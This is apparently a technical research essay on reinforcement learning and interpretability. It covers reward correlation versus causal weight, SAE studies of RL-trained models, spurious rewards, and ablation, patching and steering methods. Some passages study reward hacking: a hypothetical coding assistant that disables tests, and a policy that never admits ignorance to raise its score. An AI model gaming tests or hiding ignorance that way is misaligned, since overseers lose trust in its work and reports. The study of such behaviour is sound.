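GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the push against a behaviour fades more slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer. In very large groups, the push would be −√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that show the behaviour. It would weaken from −0.5 to about −0.1 as p falls from 50% to 1%. In groups of 16 responses, however, about 85% of groups would contain no example of a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses, and those groups would give no push.

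Disabling tests has a large negative causal weight in this assistant's decisions, even though it happens in only one task out of 100. Setting the weight to zero would make the assistant disable the test half the time. The assistant is avoiding the feature, like the agent that walks around lava, so someone reading the logs might wrongly conclude that the feature plays no part in its decisions.

### Redundant features

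A feature can also go unused because another feature carries the same information about reward. Suppose the assistant writes a very short commit message (the note that describes a change to the code) whenever it disables a test, and never otherwise. The two features then have the same correlation with reward. But if they also have the same scale and their weights start equal, both weights get the same gradient and neither feature goes unused.

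One of the two features can still end up with almost no influence if the assistant learned to avoid the other first. If the assistant already disables tests only 1% of the time, the gradient on message length starts at −0.0099 and moves toward zero.

A difference in scale has a similar effect. Suppose the two actions differ by 10 units in the first feature and by 1 unit in message length. Training changes the first feature's weight ten times as much, and each unit of that weight also has ten times the effect on the choice, so the first feature accounts for 100 times as much of the change in log-odds. By the time the assistant disables tests 1% of the time, message length contributes less than 0.05 of the total log-odds change of 4.6. Changing the message length alone would move the rate from 1% to about 1.05%.

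Here message length correlates perfectly with low reward but has almost no causal weight. The arithmetic is also consistent with the contests between features described earlier, in which probes tended to follow whichever feature changed the network's activations more. A network may represent hundreds of features that accompany the same bad action, and most of them could also have almost no causal weight.

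### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Two studies from 2026 compare a model's internal features before and after reinforcement learning. Neither measures covariance within prompts, so they test the account only indirectly.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on maths problems with GRPO and saved 13 checkpoints. They then trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. Using the same SAE for every checkpoint let them follow each of its 12,288 features through training. They measured a feature's drift as the change in its average activation.

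Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that rose were active on arithmetic operators, the markers around mathematical formulas, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. The ones that fell were active on the problem's objects and units and on connecting text.

| What the feature is active on | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE, another training method |
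|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| New reasoning steps | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| Objects and units in the problem | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

The signs are more reliable than the sizes, because the paper elsewhere reports that the largest drift in the same layer is 0.060 and doesn't explain the difference in scale.

The covariance account fits this pattern fairly well. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, and responses to the same prompt differ in whether they include the wrapper, so formatting should get a strong push. The drop in objects and units is also compatible with the account. Although the prompt fixes what the problem is about, these features are active on words in the response, and responses to the same prompt can differ in how much of the problem they restate.

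The features that rose had a causal effect. When Du and colleagues added these features' directions to the original model's activations (steering), the share of responses with the wrapper rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the trained model. They report no comparable test on the features that fell. The trained model might avoid those features, or they might have faded because different text took their place.

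In a related model, the suppressed features were active on garbled characters, leaked code, endless blank lines, and stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. A response with these faults is likely to fail, and other responses to the same prompt may not have them, so the policy could plausibly learn to avoid them.

About 86% of the total rise in amplified features happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. Du and colleagues attribute the later plateau to a learning rate that shrank on a schedule. The push toward the new format apparently remained, but the steps had become too small for it to have much effect. When they continued training at a constant learning rate, the wrapper rate reached 98%. The early rise could also suggest that the push faded as the new format became common, but the wrapper rate was still only 53% at the end of the original 600 steps, where p(1 − p) is close to its maximum.

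The study also gives an example of features that are active but unused. Removing a set of arithmetic features (ablation) reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. The same features were active on logical-deduction puzzles, but removing them there had almost no effect. The researchers don't report whether the features correlated with failure on the puzzles, so this example shows that active features can go unused, but not that features correlated with low reward can.

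*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples. The researchers trained two copies of each of several models on the same maths problems, one by GRPO on its own answers and the other on worked solutions by a stronger model. They then analysed the models with a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that describes several models' activations with one shared set of features.

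The original and trained models shared most of their features under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning added many features that were nearly exclusive to the trained model and almost eliminated some of the original model's features. Reinforcement learning did far less of both, and mostly kept the existing features but changed their strengths.

The linear policy suggests why supervised fine-tuning can change features that reinforcement learning would leave unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient for weight i is φᵢ(s,a*) − φ̄ᵢ(s), where a* is the example response and φ̄ᵢ(s) is the feature's average over the policy's own responses. This is nonzero whenever the example has more or less of the feature than that average, even if the feature has nothing to do with reward. Part of the contrast may instead come from the learning rate, which Shi and colleagues set 50 times higher for supervised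 fine-tuning.

If reinforcement learning leaves most features in place, a feature whose use does not increase reward will often survive in the network. Shi and colleagues found some evidence that such features can become influential. They selected questions that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and identified features that were more active on these questions in the trained model (50 features in one model, 16 in another). Setting these features to zero in the trained models made 14% to 46% of the answers wrong. Fixing them at a high value in the original models made 12% to 56% of the answers right.

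These percentages probably overstate the features' importance. The questions were selected so that the original model got them all wrong and the trained model got them all right, so any disturbance could only move the results in the reported directions. On four-option questions, random guessing would correct a quarter of the original model's answers.

### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The covariance account cannot fully explain the gain from random rewards, because a reward that is independent of the response has zero covariance with every feature and so should have no systematic effect on the policy.

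Before training with spurious rewards, the model wrote 65% of its solutions in the style of computer code, without running any code. After training, it did so more than 90% of the time. In Qwen models, this style correlates with better answers, so using it more often could raise accuracy even though the reward didn't favour it. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same training.

An early version of *Spurious Rewards* reports that training on incorrect labels, which rewarded wrong answers, also raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Correctness correlated negatively with the training reward in that run, yet correct answers became more common. The covariance account fits this result if the reward also favoured something useful. A response that matches a plausible wrong answer is at least complete and readable, and rewarding format alone raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

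Random rewards are harder to explain. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a 50% probability can rise to 60%, but one with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favour behaviours that are already common, such as code-style solutions.

Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their training runs on the same model, the limit never applied to more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

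The paper's explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct responses a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards give them no advantage on average, so the expected loss is the whole amount. In a group of 16, that loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This smaller loss can explain why strong policies are more stable under random rewards, but not why a policy would improve.

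Chen and colleagues also tested a covariance formula for entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's responses are. The formula predicts that random rewards leave entropy unchanged, but in their experiments entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They attribute the failure to the formula omitting clipping and higher-order effects, which the derivation above also omits.

The starting model also matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialized data. Both were trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of responses. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, while the later checkpoint gained 4.5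 and 13.7. In one run, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%.

Random movements in the weights could account for part of the average gain. In a softmax policy, raising the log-odds of a 13.5% behaviour by 1 brings it to about 30%, while lowering them by 1 brings it to about 5%. The average of the two is nearly 18%, so such movements can make a rare behaviour more common on average. They would slightly reduce a behaviour that starts at 65% on average, so they can't explain the spread of code-style solutions.

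Some of the gains may not reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen the test problems in training. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. The review also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, since Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

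These results make reward correlation a weak guide to which features will change. Code-style solutions spread even though they were uncorrelated with reward, and correct answers spread despite a negative correlation. A better prediction would use the covariance between the feature and the training score among responses to the same prompt, and account for how common the behaviour already is. It would still miss the effects of the training algorithm and the starting model.

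A control run can help separate these effects. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a diagnostic baseline when evaluating training methods, and the same comparison would work for individual features. If a feature rises as much under random rewards as under the real ones, its correlation with the real reward probably did not cause the rise. The comparison would need several runs of each kind because single runs with random rewards vary widely.

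## Measuring a feature's correlation with reward

The data for a reward correlation fit in a table with one row per episode, a column for each feature and a column for reward. Deciding what to include in the table is harder than computing the correlation from it.

### Choosing the features

The simplest features are attributes that a person or a language model can label by reading a response. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses 50 such attributes to predict human preferences with a linear model. In one collection of choices between chatbot answers, "implies a misunderstanding" gets a coefficient of −0.215 and "focuses on human behavior and nationality" gets −0.122. A misunderstanding plausibly makes an answer worse. It is less clear why the other attribute should, so it may be a spurious feature that goes along with low reward. (Each coefficient holds the other attributes fixed, so its sign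 can differ from that of the plain correlation.)

A person or a model first has to put such attributes into words. A linear probe needs labelled examples instead. An SAE produces thousands of features without labelled examples, but the analyst then has to work out what each one means.

The SAE can come from a different model than the policy under study. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy, then ran the transcripts through a different model and applied an SAE with about 262,000 features to that model's activations. Features found this way describe the text of an episode, not what the policy itself represents.

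An SAE feature has a value at every token, and a Diplomacy transcript runs to about 50,000 tokens, so Yan and colleagues had to reduce each feature to one number per game. They used four summaries: whether the feature was ever active, its maximum, its mean and its sum. The choice can matter a good deal, because a sum grows with the length of the transcript and so picks up any correlation between length and reward, while "ever active" may be true of almost every long game.

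Their main analysis correlated features with the training step rather than with reward. To check the results, they showed language models two short samples of play and asked which came later in training. Describing the feature to the models significantly improved their answers for only 9 of 20 individual features, but for 26 of 29 groups of related features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a problem that particularly affects negative correlations. If an SAE allows too few features to be active at once, each learned direction absorbs positive pieces of features that tend to occur with it and negative pieces of features that tend not to. In the paper's example, a "French poetry" feature might contain some negative "Harry Potter". Such a feature could correlate with reward because of Harry Potter, and nobody could tell this from its label.

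### Choosing the episodes and the reward

The reward column can hold true reward, a reward model's score or the score used in training, and a feature can correlate differently with each. In the Diplomacy runs, the training score came mainly from territory, but the agent also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases. A feature that is active in friendly messages could therefore correlate with the score even if those messages never helped the agent gain territory.

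A feature's correlation with reward also depends on the policy that produced the episodes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with true reward over the states and actions of a chosen base policy. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy that maximizes average speed can earn less true reward than human drivers do.

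Similarly, the deprecation warning in the earlier example has a correlation with success of −0.45 on the full set of tasks but zero on the hard ones alone. The correlation on the full set would also be zero if further training raised the success rate on hard tasks to 90%, even if the assistant treated warnings exactly as before.

A feature's correlation with success can differ widely between models. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between a model's number of reasoning steps and its success at programming tasks. The correlation was 0.79 for one model, 0.22 for o3-mini, and weak for others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard tasks.

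### The estimate and its interval

For episodes with feature values fᵢ and rewards Rᵢ, the plain (Pearson) correlation is:

r = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme values. Studies that compare two groups of episodes often report Cohen's d instead, the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation within groups. If the groups are the same size, r is approximately d/√(d² + 4).

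To get a 95% confidence interval for r, the analyst converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], calculates z ± 1.96/√(n − 3) for n episodes, and converts both endpoints back to correlations. For the warning, with n = 1,000, the interval runs from about −0.50 to −0.40. This formula assumes independent episodes, but several responses to one prompt are not independent, so it is safer to resample whole prompts with replacement many times, recompute r each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

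Neither coefficient is a good summary of a relationship that changes direction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that accuracy first rises with the length of a model's reasoning, then peaks and falls. The rise and fall could cancel out, leaving a correlation close to zero even though length is informative. Plotting average reward for short, medium and long responses would show the pattern.

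### Controlling for difficulty and length

A confounder is something that affects both the feature and the reward, as difficulty does with the warning. The partial correlation estimates what remains when a confounder z stays fixed:

r(f,R | z) = [r(f,R) − r(f,z) × r(R,z)] / √[(1 − r(f,z)²)(1 − r(R,z)²)]

If z is 1 for hard tasks and 0 for easy ones, the correlation with z is 0.65 for the warning and −0.69 for success. The product of these is −0.45, the same as the plain correlation between the warning and success, so their partial correlation controlling for z is zero. If there are several confounders, the analyst regresses the feature and the reward separately on all of them and correlates the prediction errors.

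Controlling for a confounder works only if the analyst measures it well. If the difficulty labels were wrong for a random 20% of tasks, the partial correlation would be about −0.36, and the warning would still look like an independent sign of failure.

Comparing several attempts at the same task avoids the need for difficulty labels. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 reasoning traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 competition maths questions and 198 science questions. They subtracted the question's average trace length from each trace's length, did the same for correctness, and correlated the results. Anything constant within a question, including its difficulty, drops out, which leaves only the within-state part of the covariance. They excluded questions that a model always or never got right, because these provide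 no information.

For most models, traces were less often correct when they were longer or when a larger share of their text reviewed earlier steps. On maths, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces with more review were more often correct. The most consistent predictor was the share of steps in abandoned branches of reasoning, which correlated negatively with correctness in all ten models on both sets of questions. This feature is probably not spurious, because accuracy improved substantially when Feng and colleagues cut the abandoned branches out of incorrect traces. The branches therefore seem to harm the reasoning that follows them.

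Comparing attempts at one task doesn't control for length, because length varies between attempts. Whether to control for it depends on whether the feature causes it. If repeated checking makes some responses so long that they run out of tokens and fail, holding length fixed would hide this effect on reward. If length is merely correlated with checking, leaving it uncontrolled could make checking look harmful when it isn't. An analyst who doesn't know which is true can report the correlation with and without controlling for length.

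Another option is to rewrite responses, as in *RATE*, while keeping length about the same. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to make a vague answer more precise. Comparing the reward scores of the two versions gives the causal effect of vagueness rather than its correlation with reward.

### Completeness mistaken for reasoning quality

A feature can correlate with reward and still be mislabeled. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses from GRPO training. The features that best distinguished the two groups separated them with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). These features could easily be mistaken for features of good reasoning.

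Simpler differences explained much of the separation. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward responses and 69% of low-reward ones. The block of text reserved for reasoning was properly closed in 100% of high-reward responses and 83% of low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length and these two cues reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.84 for one that used all the words. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-reward response above a random low-reward one, so 0.5 is chance.

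Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the response is complete. The three cues recover more than half of the word classifier's advantage over chance, though their AUC was uncertain (±0.20). But the word classifier still scored 0.83 with digits and answer-formatting words deleted, so the groups also differed in other vocabulary. The paper doesn't describe matching the groups by problem, so subject matter or difficulty might explain some of that difference.

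The score of 0.79 was also inflated because the researchers selected the features and measured the separation on the same responses. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. A general-purpose SAE trained on ordinary text for the same language model didn't separate the groups either.

### Why sparse features tend to capture surface cues

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of mistake. In its simplified model, the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts. One is a constant cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other varies with the phrasing and order of the steps and is spread over many directions. SAE training penalizes activity, and in the idealized case the penalty shrinks each direction's activity by a fixed amount and sets any activity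 below that amount to zero.

Suppose both parts have a strength of 1, the variable part is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the fixed amount is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy (its squared size). The variable part is typically only 0.1 in each direction, so it keeps about 1% of its energy. The SAE feature that distinguishes reasoning from other text will then mostly track the cue.

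Ma and colleagues tested this on several language models, in 22 configurations. In each, they took the 100 SAE features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. When they inserted a few of the words that most activated a feature into ordinary text, 45% to 90% of the features responded. These percentages include small effects and are based on each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. Large effects were less common, at 23% to 66% in the main experiments.

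The researchers also examined 248 features that had not responded. For each feature, a language model wrote ordinary text designed to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning designed not to activate it. None met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria were strict, and reasoning could still be spread over many features. But the result suggests that when an SAE feature labelled "self-correction" correlates with low reward, the correlation may be with a few words that often accompany self-correction.

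### Features that lower a learned reward

Some early SAE work looked directly for features that lower the score of a preference model, a reward model trained on human choices. Researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter preference model, shortlisted features using an approximation that needed little compute, and then removed them one at a time to see how the score changed. Removing a feature active on "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and web addresses. Made-up links scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

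Removing the web-address features didn't close that gap, so they explained only part of the penalty. The researchers also searched only the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000, and the preference model was weak. The work showed that superficial negative features exist but did not measure how common they are.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, search for features of both signs. For each feature they add up its activity in preferred responses (h⁺) and in rejected ones (h⁻), and compute:

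s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average total activity per feature, and it keeps barely active features from getting extreme scores. *SAFER* ranks features by the absolute value of s, so features with negative scores stay in. A language model then rates how relevant the top features are to safety, and only those with the highest rating are kept. This filter discards features that distinguish the responses but are unrelated to safety, which are the ones someone looking for spurious features would want to examine.

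Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward from a language model's behaviour, without access to the original reward model. They collect responses from the model before and after RLHF, and train a network to pick out the post-RLHF response from a set that also contains four pre-RLHF responses. They use the network's score as their estimate of the reward. When they tested the method on five known reward models, the Spearman correlation between this estimate and the original reward was between 0.81 and 0.89.

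An SAE then splits the estimated reward into contributions from features:

R̂ = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

Here fᵢ is a feature's activity, ωᵢ is its fixed coefficient and c is a constant. Beigi and colleagues aim to find features behind reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward without doing the task well. They average each feature's contribution over a set of known hacked responses, perhaps 100 to 500, and flag the feature if this average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual level. In a test on length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which involved verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

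The rule never flags a feature that lowers reward. SAE activations can't be negative, so a feature's contribution has the same sign as its coefficient, and the rule excludes every feature with a negative coefficient before anyone looks at the hacked responses. The researchers regard these features as legitimate alignment and leave them in the "clean" part of the reward, which they use for further training.

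This rule can miss a feature that a policy exploits by avoiding it. Suppose the reward wrongly penalizes "I don't know", and a policy raises its score by never admitting ignorance. The feature's contribution on the hacked responses is zero, which is higher than its usual negative value but still not positive, so the rule misses it.

A feature's contribution also differs from its correlation with the estimated reward, because features occur together:

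Cov(fᵢ, R̂) = Σⱼ ωⱼ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ)

A feature with a coefficient of zero can correlate strongly with low reward if it tends to appear alongside features that lower the reward. This correlation is meaningful only among responses to the same prompt. The method can't determine how rewards compare across prompts, since a reward with a different constant added for each prompt would explain the behaviour equally well.

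### Rare features, selected episodes and many tests

Rare features have weak correlations even when they always accompany failure. If a feature appears in a share p of episodes, the overall success rate is s, and every episode with the feature fails, the correlation is:

r = −√[p × s / ((1 − p)(1 − s))]

With a success rate of 69%, a feature that appears in one episode in 1,000 can't have a correlation below about −0.05, so it is easy to miss in a list ranked by correlation. Comparing success rates with and without the feature is more informative, but the samples are often small. Ten failures in ten appearances are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

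Training makes the correlation harder to measure because a policy seldom shows behaviours it has learned to avoid. Episodes from an earlier checkpoint may contain more examples, but the correlation measured from them applies to the earlier policy.

Selecting episodes by reward distorts the estimate too. Nagilla and colleagues kept only responses with rewards of at least 2.0 or at most 0.5. This is a reasonable way to find differences, but it exaggerates them. If a feature and reward are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.2, keeping only the top and bottom tenths of rewards strengthens the correlation to about −0.35. Selection can also weaken a negative correlation. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* analyzed length without the responses that hadn't finished within the token limit. These are long by definition, so counting them as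 failures would have made the correlation between length and success more negative.

Testing thousands of features produces many false correlations by chance. If none of 16,384 features were related to reward, testing each at the 5% significance level would still pick out about 820 on average, half of them with negative correlations. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it accepts. It sorts the p-values of all M features, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/M, and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values.

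Beigi and colleagues use this procedure and calculate each p-value by comparing the hacked responses with about 1,000 random samples of ordinary ones. That may be too few samples, because accepting 22 of the 16,384 features would require p-values below about 0.00007, and 1,000 samples can't establish a probability that small.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different method, knockoffs, to find SAE features that predict whether a film review is positive. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the review. A model then predicts the review's sentiment from the features and their copies, and a feature passes only if its coefficient is larger than its copy's by a wide enough margin. The comparison ignores signs, so features that predict a negative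 review can also pass. With a limit of 10% on the expected share of false discoveries, 129 of 512 features passed.

Those 512 were the most active of 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important ones. Knockoffs can also miss unused features, because they test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, and a redundant feature tends to fail that test. The short commit message that accompanies a disabled test would probably fail, despite its perfect correlation with low reward. Plain correlations among responses to the same prompt, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a second check on new episodes, would be more likely to find it.

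## Measuring a feature's causal weight in the policy

Many features in a log of episodes change together, so measuring one feature's causal weight requires an intervention. The main interventions are editing the policy's input and, inside the network, ablation, patching and steering. They can give different results for the same feature, so a low score from one isn't enough to conclude that the policy doesn't use the feature.

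### Editing the input

In an input edit, the experimenter inserts or deletes a deprecation warning in each of the coding assistant's tasks, then runs the assistant on both versions and compares the probabilities of its next actions.

An input edit measures the warning's total effect on behaviour, including any effect through parts of the network that nobody has identified. It doesn't show which internal features carry that effect. It also works only if the edit changes nothing else, which is easy to ensure for a warning but hard for a property like politeness.

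*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes this kind of test on robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. The researchers gave one policy, Pi0.5, six versions of its instructions, including an empty one, a negated one and one that named a different object. They found no significant difference between the versions over at least 3,396 episodes (p = 0.25). This suggests that the instruction had little weight in those tasks, although a p-value alone doesn't show how large an effect the test could have missed.

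An early method for reinforcement learning combines edited states with comparison policies. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, trained a simulated taxi to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. They added a passenger descriptor that correlated with the destination, then scrambled the destination feature during training so that the policy would learn to follow the descriptor instead. Their test has four steps:

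1. Find critical states, meaning states that the policy values more highly than any state it could reach in one move.
2. Change one feature of a critical state, and keep the change only if the policy has almost never visited the resulting state.
3. Run the policy from there for a few moves, and do the same with comparison policies that trained without certain features.
4. Flag the state if the original policy does badly and a comparison policy does much better.

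The comparison policies are necessary because changing a feature can make a task impossible. If the new destination is unreachable, every policy fails, and the failure is not evidence about spurious features.

The test flagged 4 of 16 critical states, one for each possible destination. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. Changing the destination should have changed what the taxi did, but the policy ignored that feature. The test flagged no pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In a second task, with a traffic light, it flagged one of two critical states. In that state, the policy followed the car in front through a red light.

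Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory. They built the confusion into the policies and did part of the analysis by hand. The method is also poorly suited to features that correlate with low reward, because it examines only states of locally high value and detects a change in behaviour only if the change lowers reward.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a feature from the network's computation. If the feature corresponds to a direction v in the activations h of some layer, the experimenter runs the network up to that layer and makes this replacement:

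h′ = h − [(h·v) / (v·v)] v

The rest of the network then runs on h′, which has no component along v. For an SAE feature, the experimenter sets the feature's activity to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining features. The fair baseline is the policy running on the SAE's full reconstruction, because reconstruction alone can change behaviour. In one test on a robot policy, reconstruction with no features removed cut the success rate from 96% to 8% when the SAE worked on averages over tokens, but only to 94% when it worked token by token.

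In a different CoinRun agent from the one that ran past the coin, a feature that predicted failure did matter. The agent's network lowered its estimate of success when it detected a buzzsaw or an enemy. Researchers identified the directions for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, and edited the weights to block one direction or the other from the next layer. They ran each version on 10,000 levels.

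| Share of levels failed because of: | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the kind of failure it was expected to increase. Failures from enemies moving right also rose, possibly because enemies can turn around. The original agent avoided buzzsaws, so it almost never failed because of one.

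The researchers also edited the input to make the buzzsaws invisible. The original agent then failed because of buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, an increase about two and a half times the one from removing the direction. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The ablation therefore understated how much the agent depended on seeing them.

### Patching between two runs

Patching copies part of the network's activity from one run into another. The experimenter runs the policy on a source input and a base input, then repeats the base run with the feature's value from the source run. If the output moves towards the source run's output, the feature can contribute to the difference between the two outputs. The network does produce the copied value, which isn't always true of the zero used in an ablation. However, that value may never occur together with the rest of the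 base run's activity.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, distinguishes noising from denoising by the direction of copying. Noising copies a component's activity from a rejected response into the run on the preferred one, to test whether the component is necessary for the high score. Denoising copies the activity from the preferred response into the run on the rejected one, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the high score.

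Patching a whole layer reveals little about any single feature. When Pi0.5 received an empty instruction, the similarity between its behaviour and normal fell to 0.775. Copying one layer's activity from a normal run raised the similarity to 0.997, but the copy included everything the layer represented.

### Steering

In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activations h, giving h′ = h + αv, and runs the rest of the network on the result. Repeating this for several positive and negative values of α gives a dose–response curve. Steering tests whether later parts of the network would respond to the feature, even if it is inactive on the test inputs.

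Any large enough disturbance can change behaviour, so steering experiments need a control. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on puzzles that require combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.98. They then steered along the probe's direction at the same point in 97 partly written responses.

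| Steering strength | Accuracy, probe direction | Accuracy, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

Without steering, accuracy was 57.7%. At every strength, the difference in accuracy between steering with the probe direction and with the random one was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the added vector was already as long as a typical activation at strength 1. The probe direction with its sign reversed predicts failure, so it is a rare example, in an actual policy, of a feature with a strong negative correlation with reward and no detectable causal effect. However, steering began after the model had written out its reasoning, so the direction might have mattered earlier.

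### A causal-weight score

The interventions need a common scale. For one action and n test inputs, let pᵢ⁺ be the action's probability on input i with the feature present and pᵢ⁻ its probability with the feature absent. The causal-weight score W is the average difference:

dᵢ = pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻

W = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

95% interval: W ± 1.96 × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose inserting a warning into 400 tasks raises the probability of reading the changelog by 0.4 percentage points on average, with s equal to 5 points. The interval then runs from −0.1 to +0.9 points.

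The estimate is this precise because the experimenter reads the probabilities directly from the network. Sampling one action per version would raise the margin of error from 0.5 points to about 5.5 if the assistant read the changelog about 20% of the time. For behaviours that span a long response, the experimenter usually has to sample, so each prompt needs many responses. The confidence interval should then come from resampling whole prompts, as for correlations.

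W can hide effects that cancel. If the warning makes the action 10 points more likely in half the tasks and 10 points less likely in the other half, W is zero. An unsigned score avoids this:

V = average over inputs of ½ Σₐ |p⁺(a) − p⁻(a)|

V is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. Unlike W, it can't be negative, so even a meaningless disturbance gives a positive score. A feature's V is therefore informative only when compared with the V of random directions of the same size.

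Both scores can also hide a rare but large effect, since a change of 50 points on one input in 100 raises the average by only half a point. Listing the largest individual changes as well helps reveal such effects. If none of 400 independently chosen inputs shows a large change, the share of inputs that would could still be as high as about 0.75%.

An experimenter who wants to call a weight low needs to choose a threshold in advance, perhaps 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Yeung and Ramaswamy's steering result would not meet this standard. If the two sets of 97 runs are treated as independent, the difference of 2.1 points at strength 1 has a margin of error of about 14 points. They found no effect, but their test could easily have missed a 10-point effect.

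### Active but unread, or merely inactive

Ablating a feature can have no effect either because the policy gives it no weight or because it is inactive on the test inputs. In a linear policy with two actions, the log-odds of one action are b + wf, where f is the feature's activity, w is its weight and b covers everything else. Ablation changes the log-odds by −wf, which is zero if either w = 0 or f = 0. Steering can distinguish the two cases because it adds α to f, which changes the log-odds by wα whatever the value of f.

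| Test | Active but unread | Inactive, but the policy would read it |
|---|---|---|
| Record its activity on the test inputs | Above zero | Zero |
| Ablate it | No change | No change |
| Steer with it | No change | Behaviour changes |
| Edit the input to activate it | No change | Behaviour changes |

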